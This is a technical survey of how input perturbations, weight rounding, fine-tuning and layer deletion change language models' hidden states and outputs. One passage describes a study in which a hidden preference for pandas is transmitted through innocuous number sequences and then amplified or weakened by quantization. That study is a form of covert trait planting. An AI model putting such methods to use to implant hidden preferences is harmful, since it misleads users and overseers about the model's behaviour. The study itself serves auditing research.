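Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed school maths problems in ways that should not affect the answer. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and rewrote numbers in another 336, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". Mistral-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 45% of the pairs of original and changed problems, Llama-3-8B on 34% and Qwen2.5-7B on 29%. Rewriting numbers affected all three models more than replacing names did. Because the study did not count changes from wrong to right, its results do not show how much of this is lost accuracy and how much is general instability.

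To find where the runs separate, Han and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and noted the first one where its top word differed between the original and the changed problem:

| Model | First difference, answer flipped | First difference, answer not flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 17.2 | 19.5 |

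When a changed input flips the model's answer, the logit lens predictions for the original and changed inputs diverge about two layers earlier than when the answer stays the same. The differences are statistically significant but too small to predict individual failures, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, so an early disagreement may be noise from the lens.

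Their second measure is the share of layers after the first difference at which the gap between the two lens readings grows. It predicted failures better in Mistral and Llama-3 (AUROC 0.68 and 0.59) and worse in Qwen2.5 (0.56). In Mistral, the average gap for flipped problems was 1.7 times that for stable ones at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. The last figure is unsurprising because the researchers selected the flipped problems for having different answers.

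Han and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations from the original run into the changed one at the token positions where the two differed. This restored the right answer for 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3, 3 of 60 in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5. They therefore call Llama-3's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen2.5's entangled.

The study's ablation experiment makes that reading less certain. Setting the output of a single MLP block to zero corrected 29 of the 60 Qwen2.5 failures, and removing a single attention block corrected 24. It seems odd that deleting part of the computation helped where restoring the original activations did not. However, a failure counted as recovered if the deletion worked at any one of the 28 layers, and the study reports no control for chance. In some failures, the right and wrong answers may have been so nearly tied that many arbitrary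 changes would restore the right one. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can also shift token positions, in which case patching would copy activations to the wrong words.

In Llama-3, permanent repairs worked much less often than patching. Adding the average difference between original and changed activations fixed 12% of Llama-3's failures, compared with 7% of Qwen2.5's and 5% of Mistral's. Patching fixed a larger share of failures in Mistral than in Qwen2.5.

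### Sensitivity, causal effect and repair

Labiosa and colleagues measured the sensitivity, causal effect and repairability of each layer in the same models, whereas earlier work had usually measured only one of these properties. They tested Phi-3.5, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with added typos, scanning errors, irregular spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like spellings and homophones. Sensitivity is the cosine divergence at a layer. Causal effect is the share of failures corrected by patching in the clean activation at that layer. Repairability is the change in accuracy from a small trained adapter at that layer.

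In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, divergence was large at the start, and the later layers removed between a fifth and three fifths of it. In the other three models, it started small and grew with depth. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of late to early divergence rose from 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.9 at 7 billion and 4.1 at 14 billion.

Patching worked best in early layers, from layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and from layer 1 in Llama-3. Across layers, the rank correlation between sensitivity and causal effect was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3. In Phi-3.5, this negative correlation is possible only if the initial spike in divergence is short, so that divergence is already low in most of the layers where patching works.

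Divergence could be greatest in the last layer simply because an early error grows as it passes through the network. Suppose layer 3 processes a word incorrectly and adds an error of length 1 to the residual stream, and each of the next 25 layers lengthens the error by 10%. By the end, its length is about 10.8. The last layer lengthened the error by the same percentage as each of the 24 layers before it, and correcting layer 3 would have prevented the whole error.

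The patching method may contribute to the advantage of early patches. After a late patch, the layers below it still hold the prompt's perturbed activations, and newly generated tokens attend to them. An early patch leaves fewer such layers, so it could work better even if early layers had no special role.

The negative correlation is also based on only two models. As a check, Labiosa and colleagues patched all layers at once, which should correct nearly every failure. This corrected 100% of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3, but at most 67% in the other three models, so they treat the results from those three as exploratory. The correlation was −0.75 in Mistral, about zero in Qwen2.5-7B and +0.39 in Gemma. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

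The adapters produced a third pattern. Each one covered about five layers and was trained on perturbed problems paired with clean answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on perturbed problems for the three models where the researchers considered the test valid.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Early middle (10–14; 8–11 in Qwen) | Layers 15–19 | Layers 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | Last layers | All layers |
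|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | not tested | −2.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Hardly any adapter helped, so the table mostly shows where an adapter does the least damage. The safer conclusion about patching is that good results did not identify good places for a repair. The paper's abstract goes further and describes the layers that the diagnostics point to as the most damaging places for an adapter, which is too strong for patching. In Phi-3.5, adapters in layers 0 to 9, where patching works best, lowered the score by about 1 point, while one in layers 10 to 14 lowered it by 5.

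Labiosa and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call cascade disruption. Patching inserts the right activation for one input, whereas an adapter changes the activations for every input, including clean ones, and those changes affect all later layers. On clean problems, the adapted and original models' activations were identical up to the adapter and differed at every layer after it, with the largest differences for the earliest adapters. The damage was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer. This would fit with errors building up over a long chain of reasoning.

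Labiosa and colleagues also warn about a mistake in their own earlier results. They had limited answers to 100 tokens and scored any reasoning that ran past the limit as empty. With that limit, an adapter trained to keep activations stable appeared to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. For a Qwen2.5 adapter, a gain of 11.6 points became a loss of 7.5. The short limit had inflated the scores of adapters that shortened answers. They recommend comparing such interventions with controls matched for answer length.

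### Corrections of equal length

Patching shifts an activation by the whole difference between two runs, which can be much larger at one layer than at another. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the same distance at every layer. They took 72 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in the original wording but wrongly after a rewrite. At each of six layers, they moved the activation of the last prompt token that fixed distance towards its value for the original wording. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

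| Layer (of 64) | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin gain | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

The same step has 20 times as much effect at layer 54 as at layer 40. The gap between the two runs was always smallest at layer 40, so the step closed half of it there and a smaller share at the later layers. The size of the gap therefore cannot explain the larger effect at layer 54. The effect also drops slightly at layer 56, which counts against the idea that patches work better the closer they are to the output.

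This peak is late, whereas Labiosa and colleagues found the greatest causal effect in early layers. The experiments are too different for these results to contradict each other. Hu and colleagues corrected only the last token. After a correction at layer 40, that token can still pick up the effects of the rewrite from earlier tokens through attention, but by layer 54 it has probably already received most of the information it uses from them. Which layer appears to cause the failure therefore depends on which tokens researchers correct, by how much, and in what kind of task.

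Direction mattered at least as much as distance. At layer 54, moving halfway to the original activation corrected 51% of the 72 failures, while random steps of the same length corrected 3%. To study this further, Hu and colleagues split the difference between the two runs after a group of layers, $\delta_b$, into a part along the incoming difference $\delta_a$ and a part $r$ perpendicular to it:

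$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r.$$

If $\delta_a$ has length 10, $q$ is −0.1 and $r$ has length 6, then $\delta_b$ has length $\sqrt{9^2 + 6^2} = 10.8$. Rotating $r$ to any other direction perpendicular to $\delta_a$ leaves that length unchanged but can raise or lower the margin. Measures such as Euclidean distance and growth per layer don't detect this rotation.

They tested this by replacing each failed rewrite's perpendicular direction with that of a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping all lengths the same. This corrected 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions in a matched control. The reverse swap made 34% of successful rewrites fail, compared with 1% in the control.

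A score that includes distances can still predict failures, but it outperformed the original margin alone only on the questions used to develop it. The score combines the margin, the difference at layer 52 and the growth of that difference up to layer 54. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the development questions, compared with 0.87 for the margin alone, and 0.93 on a new set, compared with 0.96 for the margin alone.

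Hu and colleagues found no single direction that represents failure. They tested the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. Their corrections also require the activation for the original wording, which would not be available to a deployed model.

### When activations change too little

A network can also fail by responding too little to a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They used invertible networks, in which each final activation corresponds to exactly one image. A few entries of that activation serve as class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining entries of another and ran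 the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first.

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the fault partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Once a network has found enough evidence to name the class, using the rest does little to reduce this loss. They added a term that penalizes information about the class in the ignored entries.

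In a follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that reducing one of the two faults can worsen the other. They made small changes to images that altered the class human observers assigned to them. Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations often kept their original answer, which was now wrong. A wide activation plateau is therefore desirable only if the correct answer is the same across it.

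Metamers extend the test to ordinary networks, which can't be run backwards. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural one. Researchers make it by starting from noise and adjusting it until the activations match. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that people often could not recognise metamers made from late layers, although the network responded to them much as it did to the originals. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which means many of these invariances are specific to one model. Changes to training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

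Different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a language model, so exact metamers should be very rare. Prompts with different meanings could still produce nearly identical activations. None of the four 2026 studies of input perturbations edited a problem in a way that changed its solution, so they don't estimate how often language models respond too little to such changes.

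## How changed weights alter hidden states

A changed weight affects a model's hidden states on every prompt, unlike a typo, which affects only the prompt that contains it. Developers routinely change weights by rounding them to save memory or by training a finished model on new data. Rounding every weight inside a large model's layers to 4 bits can lower its accuracy by less than a percentage point, even though its hidden states change noticeably.

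### A weight change as an activation change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $D$ is the change to that matrix. Then

$$(W + D)h = Wh + Dh.$$

The layer's output changes by $Dh$, as if an experimenter had added a fixed vector to it, except that $Dh$ depends on the input.

If the entries of $D$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$, each entry of $Dh$ has standard deviation $s\|h\|$. With $n$ outputs, the norm of $Dh$ is about $s\sqrt{n}\,\|h\|$. For $n = 4{,}096$ and $s = 0.001$, this is about 6.4% of the norm of $h$.

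The weight noise $D$ is random but stays fixed once added. For two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, the expected dot product of $Dh_1$ and $Dh_2$ is $s^2 n\,(h_1 \cdot h_2)$, so the angle between the two disturbances is about the same as the angle between the activations. Tokens with similar activations therefore get similar disturbances, which do not cancel out over many tokens.

With 4,096 inputs, this noise matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 4.1. The matrix $4.1\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, has the same norm but changes the output by $4.1\,(v \cdot h)\,u$. This change is 64 times as large as the one from the noise when the activation points along $v$, and zero when it is perpendicular to $v$. The size of a weight change therefore determines its typical effect on a random input, but real activations are not random, so the effect on them also depends on their direction.

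Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, produces changes of the concentrated kind. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ for one token is $g\,h^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A gradient step of size $\eta$ over several tokens thus changes the output for a new activation $h$ by

$$Dh = -\eta \sum_t g_t\,(h_t \cdot h).$$

The change is largest for activations that resemble those in the training data, and it points in directions that affect the loss. Common optimisers rescale the entries of the gradient, so this formula is only approximate. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains fewer parameters, uses the product of two thin matrices instead of a full matrix $D$, which confines $Dh$ to a few directions. Rounding errors don't depend on the data, only on how far each weight lies from the nearest allowed value, so they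 resemble random noise.

### Similar weight errors, different hidden errors

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) studied the rounding of a trained model's weights. They mainly used NVFP4, a format in which groups of 16 weights share a scale and each weight is rounded to that scale times 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. They rounded the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of Qwen3-32B, but not its embeddings or output matrix. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points.

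Training must give the network some way of limiting how far rounding errors in the weights move its hidden states. The norm of the rounding errors was 9.5% of the norm of the weights. The errors were just as large in a copy of the model with random weights, but its final hidden states moved 6.7 times as far relative to their length. In OLMo 3 7B, the relative error in the hidden states was 3.7 times as large before training as after it.

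### Blocks that oppose the error they receive

To find it, Chen and colleagues ran the original and rounded models on the same text. Let $\Delta h_\ell$ be the difference between their hidden states after block $\ell$ (one transformer layer), and $\Delta u_\ell$ the difference between the vectors that the block adds. Since $\Delta h_\ell = \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta u_\ell$,

$$\|\Delta h_\ell\|^2 = \|\Delta h_{\ell-1}\|^2 + \|\Delta u_\ell\|^2 + 2\,\Delta h_{\ell-1} \cdot \Delta u_\ell.$$

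Suppose the incoming error has length 10 and the block adds an error of length 4. If the two are perpendicular, the total error grows to about 10.8. If the cosine between them is −0.2, so that the added error points slightly against the incoming one, the total stays at 10, because the cross term 2 × 10 × 4 × (−0.2) = −16 cancels the 4² = 16 that the added error contributes to the squared length.

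With random weights, the last term was never more than 0.16% of the size of the one before it, so the squared errors added up. In trained Qwen3-32B, this term cancelled 50% of the added squared error over the first 48 of 64 blocks. In OLMo 3 and Pythia, the cosine was near zero at the start of training and became negative in most blocks as training went on.

A block's rounded weights would produce a new error even with a clean input, and the block also responds to the error already in its input. These two parts of the new error had similar lengths, but the response to the incoming error supplied 99.9% of the cancellation. The direct effect of the rounded weights had almost no consistent direction relative to the incoming error. The mechanism therefore does not depend on rounding the weights, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they rounded activations instead.

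For small errors, the response is roughly $J_f\,\Delta h$, where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the vector that the block adds. Cancellation means that $\Delta h^\top J_f\,\Delta h$ is negative. This is compatible with the earlier finding that MLPs amplify random perturbations on average, because a block can reduce an error along the error's direction while adding a larger one perpendicular to it. The blocks also don't simply cancel whatever is in the residual stream, since the vector that a block adds had a positive cosine with the hidden state in about two thirds of blocks, while the cosine between the two errors was negative in 83%.

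Chen and colleagues then removed the effect in blocks 17 to 48 by turning each block's new error perpendicular to the incoming one while keeping its length. The relative error at the end of the network rose to 2.9 times its normal value. When they instead reversed every new error that opposed the incoming one, the relative error rose to 8.4 times normal. Both changes also sharply increased the KL divergence of the output. Removal also made the blocks add more error of their own, so the cancellation normally prevents some later errors. The edited errors are artificial, and part of the damage could come from pushing activations in directions that the network handles badly for other reasons. But the damage was large, and removal also increased the error in Qwen3-8B.

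These averages leave out about 0.3% of token positions, where the original and rounded activations differed in length by more than half at some layer. When they are included, the opposing response cancels 30% of the relative error instead of 50%, averaged over several models and datasets. The mechanism seems to fail once an error gets too large.

### A rotated final state

The error that survives is not small. Averaged over three datasets, it was about a quarter of the length of Qwen3-32B's final hidden state. Chen and colleagues split it into a change of length and a change of angle:

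$$\frac{\|\Delta h\|^2}{\|h\|^2} = (\rho - 1)^2 + 2\rho\,(1 - \cos\alpha).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the two lengths and $\alpha$ is the angle between the original and rounded hidden states. The second term accounted for 89% to 99% of the squared error at different depths, so the change is mainly a rotation. After the final normalisation, the angle averaged 12.5 degrees.

That rotation has little effect on most word scores. A word's score depends on the angle between the hidden state and that word's row of the output matrix, and this angle changed by only 0.16 degrees on average. In $d$ dimensions, a rotation in a random direction changes the angle to a fixed vector by about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ times the size of the rotation. For Qwen3-32B, this predicts an angle change 90 times smaller than the rotation, close to the measured factor of 79. The reduction comes from the number of dimensions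 and would apply to an untrained network too.

The scores of the most likely words also changed least in relative terms. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the angle $\theta$ between the hidden state and the word's row, since the relative change is proportional to $\tan\theta$, which is 1.7 at 60 degrees and 11.4 at 85 degrees. But the softmax depends on absolute differences between scores, and the absolute change is proportional to $\sin\theta$, which is 0.87 and 1.00 at the same angles. Angles alone therefore cannot explain why the probabilities of likely words were also more stable. They were also more stable because a word's log-probability changes by roughly its own score change minus the probability-weighted average change, and these two terms almost cancel for a word with nearly all the probability.

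The most likely next word still changed at 8% to 13% of positions. The experiments fed both models the same text, so they do not measure how far generated texts would diverge.

### Faster drift at three bits

Coarser rounding can introduce more error than the cancellation removes. *RDQ* (Singh, 2026) reports that the perplexity of Llama 3 8B, the exponential of its average prediction error per token, was 5.56 without rounding, 5.83 with simple rounding to 4 bits, and 14.09 with 3 bits. At 3 bits, the divergence between the original and rounded activations also grew steeply with depth.

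Going from 4 bits (16 levels) to 3 bits (8 levels) makes each rounding step 15/7, or about 2.1, times as large. If the loss rises with the square of the error, as it should for small errors near a minimum, rounding to 3 bits should increase the loss 4.6 times as much as rounding to 4 bits. Calculated from Singh's perplexities, the factor is 4.6 for Mistral 7B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and 19 for Llama 3 8B. Only Llama is far outside the range where a quadratic approximation works.

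Singh reduced the drift by fitting each layer's scales to the activations it receives from the layers already rounded, instead of to activations from the unrounded model. This lowered Llama's 3-bit perplexity to 7.55. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. Singh describes a perplexity of 10.31 as worse than one of 14.09, although lower is better, and reports the same 10.31 for two different models. At 4 bits, most of the established methods in the comparison score worse than simple rounding, which suggests that the test conditions differed. Singh's formula for the drift also sums the errors of earlier layers as if they passed through later layers unchanged, which conflicts with the response that Chen and colleagues measured.

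### Equal errors with opposite effects

Two sets of rounding errors of nearly the same size can move a model's behaviour in opposite directions. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences generated by a copy of the model that had been prompted to love pandas. The sequences contained no mention of pandas, but the tuned models named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for controls. Quantizing the tuned models to 4 bits with HQQ raised this probability to between 61% and 67%, while using NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%, although the sizes of the two methods' errors differed by only about 4%.

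Next, Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, which changed their positions but not their sizes. Over four shuffles, the panda's probability ranged from 25% to 77%. All 50 test prompts asked for a favourite animal, so their activations were probably similar. Each arrangement of errors would then shift them in nearly the same direction, and averaging over the prompts would not remove the shift. The shift need not be large, because the softmax is steep near a probability of 55%, where raising the panda's logit by 1 brings its probability to 77%.

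This cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on text that openly praised pandas started at about 51%, and their probabilities stayed between 36% and 58% under the same kinds of change. But their weights had moved by a different amount during fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether the hidden form of training caused the instability. The experiment also covers only one model and one preference.

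At layer 14, the direction that fine-tuning had added kept over 93% of its strength under both HQQ and random noise of the same size. HQQ strengthened the preference while the noise weakened it, but a probe for that direction would have missed this difference.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect when the change is much larger. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) replaced the weights in each matrix with a small set of shared values, then altered those values in a single MLP matrix. In a compressed 3-billion-parameter Llama, replacing the shared values with random ones changed the matrix by 310% of its norm and raised perplexity from 12 to 21. Shuffling the existing values changed the matrix by 199% but raised perplexity to 460.

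When Aizpurua and colleagues kept the original order of the shared values, the damage was usually slight. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the values with random ones sorted into that order changed the matrix by 52% of its norm but raised perplexity only from 9.08 to 9.17. This replacement resembles multiplying the whole matrix by a constant $a$, which gives $D = (a-1)W$, so $Dh$ changes the length of the layer's output but not its direction. Preserving the order is not sufficient, however. Stretching the values without reordering them increased their variance 55-fold and raised perplexity to 1,160. Restoring the original mean and variance brought perplexity back to 9.09.

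### Single influential weights

In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that removing one weight out of billions could destroy a language model's ability to write text. They called such weights "super weights" and linked them to rare, extremely large activations. Aizpurua and colleagues cite super weights as evidence that some structure in the weights is essential, even though most exact values are not.

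The formula for $Dh$ shows why removing one weight can change the output so much. Removing the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ changes output $i$ by $-W_{ij}h_j$ and leaves every other output unchanged. If the weight is 1 and its input is 500, which makes up nearly all of the length of $h$, the output vector moves by a distance of 500. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on all 16.8 million weights of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would move the output vector by only about 32, even though the noise has four times the norm of the removed weight.

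Ordinary rounding can leave a super weight almost intact. In NVFP4, the largest weight in a group sets the scale, so it lands close to the highest allowed value. Smaller weights in the group can be rounded to zero. If the largest weight is 1, the smallest nonzero value is about 0.08, and any weight below about 0.04 becomes zero. A model's average tolerance to rounding therefore does not predict the effect of deleting a super weight or corrupting it through a hardware fault.

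### Drift from noise, rounding and fine-tuning

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared several changes using the same measures. He averaged each prompt's final-layer activations over its tokens and computed the cosine distance between every pair of prompts. His main measure of drift, Shesha, is 1 minus the rank correlation between these distances before and after the change. The table compares it with CKA and Procrustes distance, both converted so that higher values mean more drift. The first seven rows are averages over 16 models, and the last covers 23 pairs of models.

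| Change | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, level 0.05 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.5 | 71.6% | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| 8-bit rounding | 2.1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 4-bit rounding | 6.2% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| LoRA, rank 8, scale 0.01 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64, scale 0.01 | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| LoRA, rank 8, scale 0.1 | 44.1% | 32.4% | 39.4% |
| Instruction tuning | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

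Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, changed the geometry about four times as much as 4-bit rounding did, as measured by Shesha. However, the paper's text gives lower Shesha values for rounding, 0.74% at 8 bits and 3.6% at 4 bits. Raju does not say whether the Gaussian noise was added to the weights or the activations. He describes the LoRA updates only by their rank and initial scale, so they were apparently random matrices rather than trained ones.

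The figure for instruction tuning may partly reflect changes in the input. Raju wrapped prompts in a chat template if a model had one, and many base models do not. The tuned model may therefore have processed extra tokens, which were also included in the average. One of the 23 pairs compared two Pythia models trained on different versions of the same data, without instruction tuning. Its drift, 10.6%, was among the lowest.

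Shesha's value for instruction tuning is about twice CKA's, and Raju concludes that Shesha is about twice as sensitive. But the two scores use different scales, and a higher value is not necessarily more informative. In tests with added noise, Shesha, CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927, 0.937 and 0.935. Raju attributes Shesha's advantage to its sensitivity to rotations. Another version of the measure, which splits the dimensions into two halves, does have this sensitivity, but the version he used for drift relies on cosine distances, which do not change when all activations are rotated together.

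### Fine-tuning on noisy data

The quality of the fine-tuning data affects how far the activations move. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models tuned on clean data with models tuned on data where 20% to 40% of examples had wrong answers, typos or grammatical errors. Wrong answers did by far the most harm. Flipping 40% of the sentiment labels cut Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy from 94% to 58%, while adding typos to the same share of examples left it at 94%. This fits the gradient formula above, in which a wrong label changes $g$, the direction of the push, and a typo mainly changes $h$.

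CKA between the clean-tuned and noise-tuned models was high in early layers and usually fell in later ones. The paper reports values of 0.11 to 0.42 under noise, compared with at least 0.89 between models tuned on clean data with different random seeds. Activations changed even for examples whose predictions stayed the same. In Qwen2's final layer with 40% flipped labels, CKA was 0.61 for those examples and 0.26 for examples whose predictions changed.

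Comparing clean seeds probably understates the role of chance. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama 2 7B reached 96%, 84% or 27% accuracy depending on the seed. A second noise-tuned model would be a better control, because two such models may differ from each other as much as either differs from the clean one.

### Flat loss and flat activations

A common explanation for tolerance to weight changes is that training ends in a flat minimum, a place where the loss rises only slowly in most directions of weight space. This does imply something about activations. Let $z = Wh$ be a layer's output for one token. If $H_W$ and $H_z$ are the matrices of second derivatives of that token's loss with respect to $W$ and $z$, and a change in $W$ affects only that token, then

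$$\text{tr}(H_W) = \|h\|^2\,\text{tr}(H_z).$$

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 s^2\,\text{tr}(H_W)$ on average. Adding noise with standard deviation $s\|h\|$ to the layer's output has the same effect. Low curvature in the weights therefore means low curvature in that layer's output, unless $h$ is very short.

The curvature of the loss depends on how the network divides its computation between layers. Take $f(x) = w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$ with a target of 1 at $x = 1$ and a loss of half the squared error. Setting $(w_1, w_2)$ to (1, 1) or (0.1, 10) gives the same function, but the curvature along $w_1$ is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. The hidden activation is a tenth as large in the second case, so changing it by 10% has the same effect on the output in both cases.

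Curvature is also local, so it can be equally low in the middle of a narrow activation plateau and a wide one, and it does not show how sharp the boundary is. A flat loss also does not mean that activations stay the same. If later layers do not use some coordinate of the residual stream, changing the weights that write to it can change the activations without affecting the loss. Chen and colleagues mention older proposals that noise during training leads networks to flat minima, but leave open whether it also trains blocks to counteract errors.

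In their measurements, rounding Qwen3-32B to 4 bits rotated its final hidden state but raised its loss by only 0.7% to 3.3%, depending on the dataset.

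## How later layers and later tokens compensate

A model's layers can partly cancel the shift that rounding causes in its hidden states. Models often still give the right answer after much larger changes, such as moving activations to distant points, deleting whole layers or flipping bits in the middle of a computation. Later layers may have offset the damage, or the model may not have needed the damaged part, and many experiments cannot distinguish these cases. During generation, a model can also correct a mistake in later tokens because its earlier output is part of its input.

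### Moving the residual stream to distant points

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for recovery from perturbation in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations at all layers for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, found the two directions along which the activations varied most, and laid a grid of about 10 by 10 points over the plane they define. They ran a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", replaced the activation at one layer with a grid point, and followed its path through the next six layers.

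Activations moved at layer 0 often ended far from their original path. Those moved at layer 31 ended even farther away, which is unsurprising because at most two layers remain to correct the shift. Those moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back closer to the original path. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model corrects itself most robustly in its lower layers, which fits poorly with the result for layer 0.

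A return to the path within this plane is also weak evidence of recovery. Each grid point has average values in the other 4,094 directions, so the replacement erases nearly everything specific to the prompt. If layers add similar vectors for most inputs, activations could return to the path even though that information is lost. The experiment tracked positions in the plane, not the model's answers. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such replacements may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other texts.

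### Deleting and swapping layers

In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that ResNets still perform well when a layer is deleted, while image networks without residual connections do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the test on transformers and finds that only the first layer is crucial.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was changing the first layer, which made the models assign almost equal probability to every word. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding.

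Swaps in the middle of the network did less harm than deletions. Let $f$ and $g$ be what two neighbouring layers add to the stream, so that the normal result is $h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))$. Deleting the second layer removes the whole last term. Reversing the order changes the result by only about

$$J_g f(h) - J_f\, g(h),$$

where $J_f$ and $J_g$ are the Jacobians of the added parts. Suppose both layers add vectors of length 10, and each passes on a tenth of any change in its input. Deletion then causes an error of length 10 and a swap an error of at most 2. Tolerance to swaps therefore suggests that neighbouring layers depend little on each other, and no later layer has to compensate.

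Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two ways to find expendable layers: swapping two layers, and copying one over the other, which eliminates one layer's computation. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers identified by copying did several times more damage than removing those identified by swapping. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests worked equally well. Similarity between layers' activations, which CKA measures, is also a poor guide to which layers can be removed. Deleting the layer selected by CKA from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer selected by swapping.

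Tolerance also depends on which layers are missing together. According to *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy collapses if a skipped or repeated block contains layers from both sides of layer 6, but repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improves it. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, kept 94% of its accuracy on maths problems when the eight layers removed were spaced apart, and 40% when they were allowed to be consecutive.

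Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness to residual connections, which create many short paths through the network, so deleting a layer breaks only some of them. If so, the robustness comes from redundancy, and the surviving paths work as they did before.

### Measuring self-repair

Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and that logit is 3 higher than its closest rival's. If removing one head reduces the lead to 1, the right answer still ranks first through redundancy alone. If the lead falls only to 2.5, something else has made up 1.5 of the 2 lost, which is called self-repair.

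McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the models had not learned it from training with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output contributes to the logit of the correct next token. They replaced that output with one from unrelated text and computed

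$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a direct effect of 0.5 disappears but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

### Separating compensation from rescaling

Normalisation can produce self-repair even if no later component responds. Let $S$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and $S'$ its value after the ablation. For a head in the last layer, with nothing else downstream,

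$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

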